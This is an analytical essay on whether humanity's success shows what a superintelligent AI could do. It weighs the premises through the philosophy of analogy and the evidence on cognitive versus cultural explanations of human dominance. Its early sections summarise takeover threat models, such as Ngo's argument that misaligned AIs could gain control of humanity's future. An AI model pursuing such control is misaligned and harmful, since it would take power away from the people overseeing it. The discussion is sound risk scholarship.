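# Does human success show what a superintelligent AI could do?

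## The argument from human success and what it assumes

The argument from human success is that the effects humans have had on the world are evidence of the effects a superintelligent AI could have. Superintelligence here means an AI, or a group of AIs, that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on the risks and benefits of AI often make the argument in a sentence or two to explain why they expect advanced AI to matter a great deal, then move on to what such an AI would want or how people might control it.

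The argument from human success is roughly as follows. Humans are not especially strong or fast, yet they farm the plains, dam the rivers and strongly influence whether gorillas survive. They can do this because they think well, work together in large numbers and make tools. A machine that did these three things much better than people could change the world as much as people have, and perhaps more.

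Written out in steps:

1. Humans have had far larger intended effects on the world than any other species.
2. Intelligence, coordination and tool use explain those effects (the *explanation premise*).
3. A superintelligent AI would have those aptitudes to a greater degree than humans (the *scale premise*).
4. Those aptitudes would bring similar effects in an AI's circumstances (the *transfer premise*).
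5. Therefore a superintelligent AI could plausibly have effects comparable to humanity's, or greater.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, as long as it includes the word "intended". Cyanobacteria changed the planet at least as much as cities have by filling the atmosphere with oxygen, but they didn't intend to. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) therefore stresses intentional control over the environment, with Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as examples. The disagreements are about the three named premises.

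### The terms

Intelligence here means the set of abilities to plan, learn, communicate, reason, remember and solve problems. Individual intelligence is the part that one mind can manage by itself, apart from what it inherits from others. Coordination is the ability of many agents to divide work, share information and act on a common plan. Tool use means making and using anything outside the mind that extends what it can do, from stone blades to software and factories.

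Capability and power are also easy to confuse. A capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. Power is the ability to bring about large changes in the world, including against resistance. An AI that can design a good vaccine on request has a capability, but getting a billion people vaccinated takes power, because it also requires factories, permits, money and people willing to be vaccinated. Most of the evidence about AI systems concerns capability, while the argument's conclusion concerns power, so the numbered version needs the transfer premise to connect them.

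### Why the definition of intelligence matters

AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition is useful elsewhere, but it makes the argument from human success circular. The explanation premise becomes the claim that humans have achieved so much because they are very good at achieving things, which explains very little. The transfer premise becomes empty too, since an ability to get results will bring results by definition. Only the scale premise still has substance, because calling an AI superintelligent already means that it can produce enormous effects. A reader who grants only that engineers will build a machine better than any human at mathematics and programming may then seem to have granted the conclusion too.

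Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, defines an "optimization process" as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces and so produces coherent effects in the real world. Yudkowsky uses the concept to show how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. For example, a passenger being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot guess which turns a local friend will take, but can be confident of arriving. The concept works well for that purpose, but it can easily be misused to explain human success. That explanation would be circular, because the definition already includes the effects to be explained.

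Carlsmith avoids the problem by defining "more intelligent than humans" to mean only being better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and expressly excludes broader notions such as "optimization power" or "achieving objectives". Solving problems, in the cluster above, should likewise mean something like finding a proof or diagnosing an engine fault, not getting one's way. On this reading all three premises could turn out false, because a system might plan and remember better than anyone alive and still change very little.

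A cluster of abilities has no single scale, which leaves some vagueness. Carlsmith does not think this matters much, because a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though many things make a house good. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a similar point in an interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). Size also has several dimensions, yet it makes sense to say that some machines are bigger than people. Ngo adds that the industrial revolution, a huge increase in the use of energy, began before anyone had a precise concept of energy. Their argument seems right for comparisons where one side is ahead on nearly everything, as a superintelligence is meant to be. It helps less with a system that is far above humans at some of these abilities and below them at others.

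### Versions of the argument

The published versions differ mostly in which of the three aptitudes they rely on. Yudkowsky relies on intelligence, and argues that people who underestimate its power will underestimate the potential impact of AI in proportion. This reasoning applies to both good and bad effects, which is why the chapter's title includes both "positive" and "negative". An AI that could do great harm could also be a powerful remedy for other dangers.

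The best-known version of the argument compares species. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the term "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019) for the possibility that humans might lose their supremacy and autonomy to more intelligent machines, as gorillas lost theirs to humans. Campanella (2024), writing in the *Taipei Times*, explains that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise, by chance, to the human line about ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate. This account explains human dominance almost entirely by individual intelligence. But Campanella also singles out complex language as the feature that sets humans apart, and language is at least as much a means of coordination as a sign of individual intelligence. If big brains were enough, a single sufficiently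 able AI system would be enough too, but if language mattered because it let people pool what they knew, the relevant question is what many systems can do together.

In a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, Yudkowsky made the same comparison with chimpanzees instead of gorillas. The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes the comparison as fairly compelling at first sight, but objects that its sample is a single pair of species.

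Carlsmith uses the species comparison to support a broader "backdrop picture", in which intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world, and building agents much more intelligent than humans is therefore playing with fire. Carlsmith calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight", for several reasons. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species is limited, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for it, even together with accumulated culture and technology. Carlsmith considers it more important that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will shape the AI systems they build.

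Russell, as Campanella reports, holds that human ancestors at some point crossed a threshold beyond which no other primate could control or compete with them. If so, chimpanzees and mice are both below it, which would explain why chimpanzees have no empire. But a threshold also weakens the step from "comparable" to "greater". If human power came from crossing a threshold, such as gaining the ability to pass on knowledge reliably, an AI that went further past it need not gain a second jump in power of the same size. That would require another threshold higher up or a steady return on additional ability, and the gorilla story by itself gives no evidence of either.

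Carlsmith draws on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in discussing the scale premise. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. Signals travel through the brain at hundreds of metres a second, and light travels through a cable about a million times faster. The skull limits the size of a brain, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Artificial systems are also much easier to copy than brains. The speed and size comparisons concern individual intelligence, while ease of copying matters more for coordination. However, the ratios describe hardware, and a chip that cycles ten million times faster than a neuron is not necessarily ten million times better at any task. The ratios are a reason to doubt that the human brain is at a natural limit, but they don't establish how much improvement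 is possible.

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo 2020) calls its version the "second species argument" because it concludes that humans might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as humans or better across a wide range of tasks. Ngo argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals, that the goals will by default conflict with what humans want, and that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future "via their superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination", which covers all three aptitudes. Ngo says the last step depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well humans cooperate politically. These are conditions on the transfer premise, and early humans faced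 nothing like them. Even so, Ngo is more confident that misaligned AIs would gain control than of either claim about goals. Ngo considers those two claims the weakest in the second species argument, and the argument from human success does not need them.

Ngo also offers a version that doesn't rely on other species. In the interview with Filan, Ngo asks listeners to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, with their thinking and their computers sped up a thousand times. They would do 500 years of thinking in six months, and Ngo points to how far science and technology have come in the past 500 years. Nobody in this example is smarter than an existing person, so it needs only speed and numbers, which makes its scale premise much easier to accept. Its comparison class is also better, because recent scientific progress is far better documented than the divergence of humans from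 other apes. The weak point is tool use. Ngo half concedes this by saying that the scientists could not engage with the outside world nearly as easily. Much of the progress of the last 500 years took place in workshops and laboratories and on ships, and the example doesn't speed up any of these.

Carlsmith likewise relies on the whole package, with intelligence at the centre, and argues that cognitive abilities give humans their power *collectively*, in the context of the culture and technology they inherit and create. A long footnote adds that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and corporations, and that this is one of the main ways the simple warning about building smarter agents could mislead. Carlsmith answers that AI systems can form groups and make technology too, which is reasonable but incomplete. If humans got their power from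 groups and their equipment, high scores on reasoning tests are not enough to show that AI systems would be powerful. Someone also has to show that these systems can organise themselves and obtain the equipment.

The report's main argument uses a more specific criterion than general intelligence. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and military or political strategy. This has an advantage over the species comparison, which depends on a claim about why hominids prospered, because historians and economists can directly examine which skills give people power now. But the criterion also assumes part of the transfer premise, since a skill that gives power to a general with an army may give much less to a system without one.

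### How to judge an argument by analogy

These are all arguments by analogy, and philosophers have worked out in some detail when such arguments deserve belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. Here the source is humanity, the target is a superintelligent AI, the known resemblances are the three aptitudes, and the further feature is a large effect on the world.

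Counting resemblances is not a good way to test an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it does not follow that congruent line segments do, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with gathering. Similarly, AI systems write in human languages and their networks loosely resemble brains, but these resemblances support the argument from human success only if the shared features helped to cause humanity's effects.

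The philosopher of science Mary Hesse made this requirement explicit in 1966. In her account, the shared features must be causally related to the further feature in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation could hold in the target. The target also must not be known to lack an essential property of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. Conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, so on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved.

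The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both conditions somewhat too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electrical fluid of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. His inference was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods. But he had a long list of matching properties and could propose an experiment. The argument from human success has one source case and a short list, so it needs a causal explanation more than Franklin's did.

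Paul Bartha's "articulation model" of 2010 turns what is right in Hesse's account into a procedure with two conditions. *Prior association* requires a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be projected onto the target. *Potential for generalization* requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent this. For example, among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that among boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the suggestion, one writes out the proof for rectangles, notes which facts it uses, and checks whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions.

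The premises of the argument from human success fit this procedure closely. The explanation premise is the prior association, the scale premise supplies the shared features to a greater degree, and the transfer premise is the potential for generalization. The explanation has to come first, because which differences between humans and AI are critical depends on how humans came by their power. If individual brainpower was the source, an AI's lack of a childhood is irrelevant. If the source was cumulative culture (knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until nobody could have invented it alone), the critical question is whether AI systems can take over that knowledge and extend it. If hands and fire were indispensable, a system without a body needs some substitute for them. Arguing about whether AI is "like us" in general won't help, because we can't judge whether a difference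 matters until someone has said what it would interrupt.

A difference between humans and an AI weakens the analogy only if the AI lacks something that human success depended on. Some differences may even favour the AI, which, unlike a trained engineer, could be copied overnight and wouldn't get tired.

A standard analogy supports the claim that the target has the same feature as the source. The argument from human success often goes further and concludes that an AI could have *greater* effects than humanity has had. This requires assuming that more of whatever caused human success would bring greater effects, and that this pattern continues beyond the range anyone has observed. The claim that an AI could match humanity's effects is therefore better supported than the claim that it could far surpass them.

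### What the conclusion does and does not claim

The argument from human success concludes that a superintelligent AI could do certain things, not that it would. Yudkowsky calls the slide from "could" to "would" the "Giant Cheesecake" fallacy. An example is reasoning that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This leaves out why the AI would want to build them. Yudkowsky finds the same gap in the argument that people should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, and in the argument that they should build one because it could save millions of lives. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the stronger claim in the subtitle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which says that superhuman AI "would kill us all". Supporting that claim requires an account of what the AI would aim at, which human success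 cannot provide.

Ngo raises a difficulty for keeping the two questions apart. Ngo attributes human success to both intelligence and a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which humans would have got nowhere. If so, the explanation premise leaves out a cause. The simplest fix is to read "could" as meaning that if the system, or a person directing it, aimed at a large effect, the system would have a good chance of bringing it about. The drive can then come from outside the system, as it does when a company assigns its staff to a product they would never have thought of making. This reading still assumes that aims supplied from outside can sustain the long, stubborn effort that human projects have needed.

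"Plausibly" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between a claim that has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation, and a claim that has some degree of probability. Responses to an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785 illustrate the difference. Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as Earth does, and that several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. The logician Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive, because it concluded so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it, because people knew so little about the other properties that might matter.

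The argument from human success is a strong case for investigating the risk from superintelligent AI, even if its premises are only fairly likely. Ngo borrows an example from Russell to argue that if a message from space announced that aliens would land within the century, people should prepare seriously even if they doubted the message was genuine. The argument is much weaker as a source of probabilities. Carlsmith accepts the argument's basic picture, but in 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at only about 5 percent, raising it to more than 10 percent a year later. Those figures depend on further premises about incentives, objectives and human responses, so they can't be derived from humans' effect on the planet alone.

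The strength of the conclusion thus depends on the evidence for the three premises. The next two sections cover the explanation premise, first why humans outstripped other species, and then whether greater intelligence has generally brought power among species, people and societies. The scale premise follows, and depends on whether AI can inherit human knowledge and add to it, how far ability can rise above the human level, and how well many AI systems can work together. The transfer premise, covered last, depends on what thinking cannot do without tools, materials and experiments, and on how an AI's position differs from that of early humans, who had no older and more powerful species watching them.

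## Why humans outstrip other species: individual intelligence or accumulated culture

The explanation premise is that humanity's effects on the world come from intelligence, coordination and tool use. Few people who study human evolution would reject any of the three, but researchers disagree about how much one person can do without inherited knowledge, and so about whether a machine that could out-think any one person would come close to matching humanity.

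The two leading accounts both use the biological term "niche", which roughly means the way a species makes its living. Humans prosper because they can reason about cause and effect, according to the cognitive niche account, or because they learn from one another so well that knowledge accumulates beyond what any one person could discover alone, according to the cultural niche account.

### The cognitive niche

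John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the term "cognitive niche" in 1987, and the psychologist Steven Pinker develops their idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010). He starts from the familiar biological fact that, apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that is harmed by losing it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armour and stealth, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences. Each of these adaptations takes many generations of natural selection.

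Reasoning lets humans adapt much faster than other species can evolve. A hunter who understands how an animal behaves can design a trap and improve it within days, while the animal's species can only evolve a defence over many generations. Pinker links this advantage to the extinctions of large animals that prehistoric humans seem to have caused when they first entered new ecosystems.

Pinker's niche involves social life as well as individual thinking. It has three parts (reasoning about causes, cooperation with non-relatives, and language), and each makes the other two more valuable. Know-how is good to trade for favours because, unlike someone who gives away a fish, a person who teaches fishing keeps what they share, and the learner gains something valuable. Language makes know-how easier to pass on, and cooperation gives people a reason to talk, since nobody gains by informing an enemy.

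Pinker cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, which has all three. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a kind of insect cloud found nowhere else. They fill the burrow with smoke by burning material from old termite nests, find the other exits by watching where smoke rises, and block them. Once, when they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one hunter knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened through the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt. The hunters probably learned to burn termite nests from earlier generations, but the one with the vine seems to have improvised.

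Pinker suggests that this happened to hominids rather than some other lineage because they already had grasping hands, walked upright, ate some meat, and lived in groups. Because their hands were free to make and carry things, even a small improvement in imagining a tool would have benefited them.

This account supports the explanation premise fairly directly. Pinker regards science, organisations and communications media as the same three abilities at a larger scale. He also thinks it unnecessary to give cultural evolution a primary role, beyond what people ordinarily call history. But that remark is about how the human mind evolved, and one can accept it while still thinking that "history" is most of the reason humans came to dominate the planet.

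### The cultural niche

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they argue that no individual is nearly clever enough to work out how to survive in even one of the habitats where people live.

Their main example is a person marooned in November on King William Island, in the central Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit who lived there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and wore five layers of footwear. They sewed waterproof seams with bone needles finer than the thread. They built snow houses with low entrance tunnels that held in the heat, and lit them with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat on a wick of moss. They hunted seals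 at breathing holes with detachable harpoon heads. They had no suitable timber for long bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn or antler and lashed a web of sinew to the back. A castaway would need most of this within weeks, including many details that look arbitrary but matter.

Boyd and colleagues use the example of a bow to explain how a group can come to know more than any of its members could discover. A small random change to the length or taper of a fairly good bow is about as likely to improve it as to make it worse, while a large random change will nearly always make it worse. Tinkering is therefore much easier than designing from nothing. An animal that cannot copy others has to start again in each generation because its improvements die with it, whereas a person starts from the best bow in the village. A hunter who copies one man's bow and another man's way of plaiting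 sinew may even end up with a better weapon than either of theirs without inventing anything.

A change to the Greenland kayak shows how little foresight cultural improvement can take. Hunters in West Greenland found that they could not aim a gun from a kayak before it veered off course. In 1824 one of them, Jens Reimer, fixed a half-submerged board to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The board was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but badly, and hid their work below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards turned out to hold the kayak steady, and over the next fifty years small changes turned them into a standard keel.

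People can also keep up a useful practice without knowing why it works. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy, and the taboo protects them from toxins, but Boyd and colleagues report that the women give quite different reasons for it. With bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, copying works better than reasoning from one's own experience. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, point out that cyanide does serious harm over the years in amounts too small to taste. A clever cook who judged by taste would have good reason to skip some of the long leaching and toasting, and would slowly poison the family.

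Copying can spread through a population without making it better off, as the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed with a simple model in 1988. His result undermines a natural defence of the cognitive niche, that copying merely saves effort because one person makes a discovery and everyone else learns it easily. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) explains why this defence fails. When copiers are rare, they do very well because they get good information without the work of discovering it. As they become common, more of them copy other copiers, and they don't notice when the environment changes. Their advantage shrinks until copying works no better than learning alone. At that point the average member of the population is exactly as well off as if copying had never evolved.

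So the effort saved by copying can't by itself explain why humans did so well. Henrich and McElreath describe two ways social learning can raise a population's average fitness. People may learn for themselves when it is easy and copy when it is hard, which brings a modest gain. Or copying may let skills build up past what anyone could learn in a lifetime, which brings a large one. This second process, cumulative culture, requires copying the details of a technique closely enough that the next learner can begin where the last one stopped.

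### The lost expeditions

The best-known evidence for the cultural niche comes from explorers who starved in places where other people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. Boyd and colleagues call his expedition the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in 1846. When food ran short, the men tried to escape on foot, and all died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps with lead poisoning from their tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to sew skins, catch seals and drive dogs. He and his crew survived and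 completed the passage.

The second case is Robert Burke's expedition across Australia from south to north. In 1860 he left a base camp at Cooper's Creek with three companions, Wills, King and Gray, and took five camels, a horse and twelve weeks of food. Henrich and McElreath describe what followed. The men reached the swamps of the north coast, but ran short of food on the way back and began to eat their pack animals. Gray died. The others got back to the base camp to find that the support crew had recently left. They failed to trap birds or rats, and never worked out how to catch the fish that local people kept giving them. They had seen Aboriginal people make bread from nardoo, a water fern, and did the same, but they grew weaker even though they seemed to be eating enough. Nardoo is toxic and hard to digest unless it is processed correctly. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because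 the Yantruwanta took him in.

These stories show that ordinary human intelligence is often a poor substitute for local knowledge, even when people have good equipment, several months or years, and their lives depend on it. Burke's party also shows how copying can fail, since they adopted a local ingredient without learning how to prepare it.

The stories of stranded explorers are weaker evidence about intelligence in general. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed, while the Netsilik lived in small groups, and it isn't clear that even Netsilik skills would have kept so many alive in one place. Many of the sailors were also ill. The examples are selected too, since a stranded crew that managed reasonably well by itself would make a poor lesson about culture. And because all the explorers had human minds, their failures can show that two years of human thought do not replace centuries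 of trial and error, but they don't rule out that some other kind of mind could have worked out what was wrong with the nardoo.

A less famous case avoids several of these problems. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew the most. By custom, the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. According to Boyd and colleagues, the group then lived for about forty years without kayaks, bows, fishing spears or the long tunnels that kept snow houses warm. They could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in the local streams. They were at home in the Arctic, remembered that the tools had existed, and badly needed them because their numbers were falling, but they could not recreate them. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their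 population grew again. Their new kayaks at first resembled the broad Baffin Island type rather than the slim West Greenland type, which suggests that they had copied the design rather than remembered it.

### Children, apes and monkeys

If social learning is what sets humans apart, the difference should appear early in life, before schooling has had much effect. In a 2007 paper in *Science*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported the largest test of this, in which they gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantity and cause. In one, for example, the participant had to follow a reward as the experimenter moved cups around. The social tasks tested learning from a demonstration, communicating, and reading another's attention or intentions. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees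 both averaged about 68 percent, and the orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 percent and the orangutans 33 percent.

That result is close to what the cultural niche account predicts. If humans just had more of every ability than other apes, the children should have led on both halves. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) summarises the conclusion Herrmann's group drew, which was that human infants already develop in a distinct way, with special skills for taking part in a cultural group. But the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average and the children were toddlers, so the finding is about which abilities come first. Equal scores at those ages don't mean that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about objects, and they plainly do not.

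*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) makes the scores harder to interpret. It reports results on the same tasks for 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons. The monkeys scored much like the apes, even though monkeys have smaller brains and the two lineages separated at least 24 million years ago. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only on space and causality, and the baboons only on causality. The causality gap came mainly from one task, using a stick to pull in food, which none of the monkeys solved. The macaques did better than the chimpanzees on the tasks grouped under "theory of mind".

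Nobody takes this to mean that macaques understand other minds better than chimpanzees do. Schmitt and colleagues note that following someone's gaze may be a simple reflex, and that an animal can pass several of the social tasks by choosing whatever is nearest the experimenter's hand. They add that the tasks come mostly from research on child development, so some may be too hard or too easy to reveal differences between animals. Pika and colleagues gave an adapted version to eight hand-raised ravens, which at four months old scored similarly to adult apes on quantities, causality and the social tasks. A test on which a young raven matches an adult chimpanzee probably misses much of what makes chimpanzees intelligent. If so, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weak evidence that their general intelligence is equal. The social gap seems better supported, at least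 for copying. Hardly any of the monkeys copied a demonstrated method of opening a tube, and the apes did not do significantly better.

Boyd and colleagues describe puzzle-box experiments in which an adult opens a box with some actions that matter and some that obviously don't. Children copy all of them, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless steps and so open the box more efficiently. The chimpanzees' strategy is better when the learner can see how the box works, but the children's is better for processing manioc, where the learner can't see what the steps are for.

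In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues, also in *Science*, tested whether groups could build one discovery on another. They used a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order, each with a better reward than the last. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. No capuchin monkey got past the second stage in 53 hours. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-old children, at least two children reached the third stage within two and a half hours. The children told each other what to do, imitated each other and gave away some of the stickers they won. Those who received more of this help got further. The chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of this.

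The correlation between help and success doesn't show that help caused success, since abler children may also attract more help. The children had also had three or four years of human upbringing, including language, before they saw the box. Still, the experiment comes closer than the test battery to measuring the disputed ability, because each group had to keep one discovery and add the next.

### Population and technology

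Some researchers put less weight on the learner's mind and more on its social surroundings. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that rank and hostility keep chimpanzees from watching skilled tool users closely, and that this limits their culture more than any inability to imitate. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males use tools in a lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer, who moves often between camps and lives with many non-relatives, may see over 300. Social structure can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised among humans don't develop human-like culture. But it points to a cause separate from individual intelligence, which is the number of people a learner can learn from.

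*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) turns this idea into a mathematical model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north used nearly all of these and hundreds more. Some of the difference arose because Tasmanians had lost tools they once made. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers 3,000 years younger. Bone tools vanished from the record about 3,500 years ago, and warm sewn clothing may have disappeared with them, while stone tools improved slightly.

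In the model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. The most common result falls short of the original by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. Results vary between learners by an amount that depends on β, and they follow a lopsided curve called a Gumbel distribution. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or a good guess.

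The average skill of the next generation then depends on three quantities. The best of *N* people stands, on average, β ln *N* above the group's mean. The typical copy of that person falls α below the original. And because the curve has a long upper tail, the average copy is 0.577β better than the typical one. Adding these gives:

change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The skill improves over the generations when the result is positive and decays when it is negative. Setting the result to zero gives the smallest group that can keep the skill, *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β = 8, this is e^7.423, or about 1,700 learners. A ratio of 7 requires about 600 learners, and a ratio of 9 about 4,600. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the required population by about 2.7.

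Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He excludes children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which leaves roughly 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. By the formula, 1,000 learners would keep a skill with a ratio of 7 but slowly lose one with a ratio of 8, which 4,000 learners would have continued to improve. This would explain why simple stone tools improved while more difficult crafts disappeared, without assuming that Tasmanians were less intelligent than mainland Australians.

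In the formula, individual ability and population can also substitute for each other. People who copy more accurately have a smaller α. Lowering α by β through better learning has the same effect on average skill as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7. Population enters through a logarithm, so its returns diminish, and ten times as many people add only 2.3β per generation. Individual ability therefore has a large effect in the model, even though it was built to show the importance of population size.

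### Objections to the Tasmania model

Nobody has measured α or β for a real craft, but Henrich hopes experimental archaeologists will try. Without those measurements, the model shows that a smaller population could have caused the losses, and which kinds of skill would have gone first, but not that this is what happened.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that Tasmanian technology may have been adequate for life in Tasmania, which would leave little to explain. Henrich replied the same year in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, but the original paper had already answered arguments of this type by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder maritime climate and hunted similar animals, yet they had bows, fishing nets, harpoons, bone tools and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many of them, and they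 kept up contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to believe that all the missing tools would have been useless in Tasmania, though some of the losses may not be real. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals rather than from fishing.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the model's assumptions, most importantly that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, and that later learning varies from place to place. In simulations where people copy only a parent, or copy whatever is most common, group size has no effect on skill. In simulations where they copy someone at random, group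 size affects skill only within a certain range.

Henrich had already considered the possibility that learners copy their parents some of the time and the most skilled person otherwise. His formula then gives the same threshold, and change is merely slower. This generously assumes that children match their parents' skill on average, and it still requires some copying of the most skilled. The disagreement therefore depends on whether apprentices in the past sought out experts, which is hard to establish. The experiments and fieldwork that Boyd and colleagues cite suggest that both children and adults tend to copy successful and prestigious people. Tasmanians very likely did so at least sometimes, but the model assumes that they always did.

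A second criticism is that people who lose their experts can practise more, or keep a craft going at a lower standard. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a fishing village that loses some of its people to disease and now catches 90 fish a day with its nets instead of 100. Under the model's assumptions, the villagers will switch to something simpler, such as hand lines. They could equally well keep the nets, since there are fewer people to feed.

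The best-known test supporting the model is a 2010 study by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, who compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies in Oceania. They found that larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relationship is loose, and Tikopia, with 1,500 people, had 22 kinds while the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000, had only 19. The sample is also small, Hawaii is an extreme case, and better fishing tools may have allowed populations to grow instead of the other way round. Vaesen and colleagues judge that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence as a whole conflicts with the models' predictions.

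The cultural niche account can be correct even if population size does not strongly affect technology. It requires that knowledge accumulate across generations and exceed what any individual could work out alone, and the Inuit evidence supports this regardless of what happened in Tasmania. The claim that more minds always mean better technology has much weaker support.

### A Stone Age genius

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, compares the two factors in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by contrasting a Stone Age genius with an average person today. The genius had a better mind, but the average person has far more power over the world, and that extra power came from other people.

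History supports the comparison. Behaviourally modern humans were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago, according to Boyd and colleagues, and nobody attributes the growth of human power since the first cities to an equal growth in brains. Pinker largely agrees. He holds that the reasoning behind modern science and government does not come naturally to anyone. Left to themselves, people count "one, two, many", think of motion as medieval scholars did, and run organisations by favouring relatives and friends. They can do better because the mind can extend ideas about space and force to abstract subjects, but each generation has to learn how from the last.

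Grace's comparison has two limits. Someone today who had to live alone in the Stone Age would lose nearly all their advantage, because most people can't smelt iron or make penicillin. Much of modern power thus comes from equipment and other people's knowledge rather than from what an average person knows. The comparison also varies culture enormously but intelligence only slightly, since the difference in intelligence between an average person and a genius is much smaller than that between a chimpanzee and a person.

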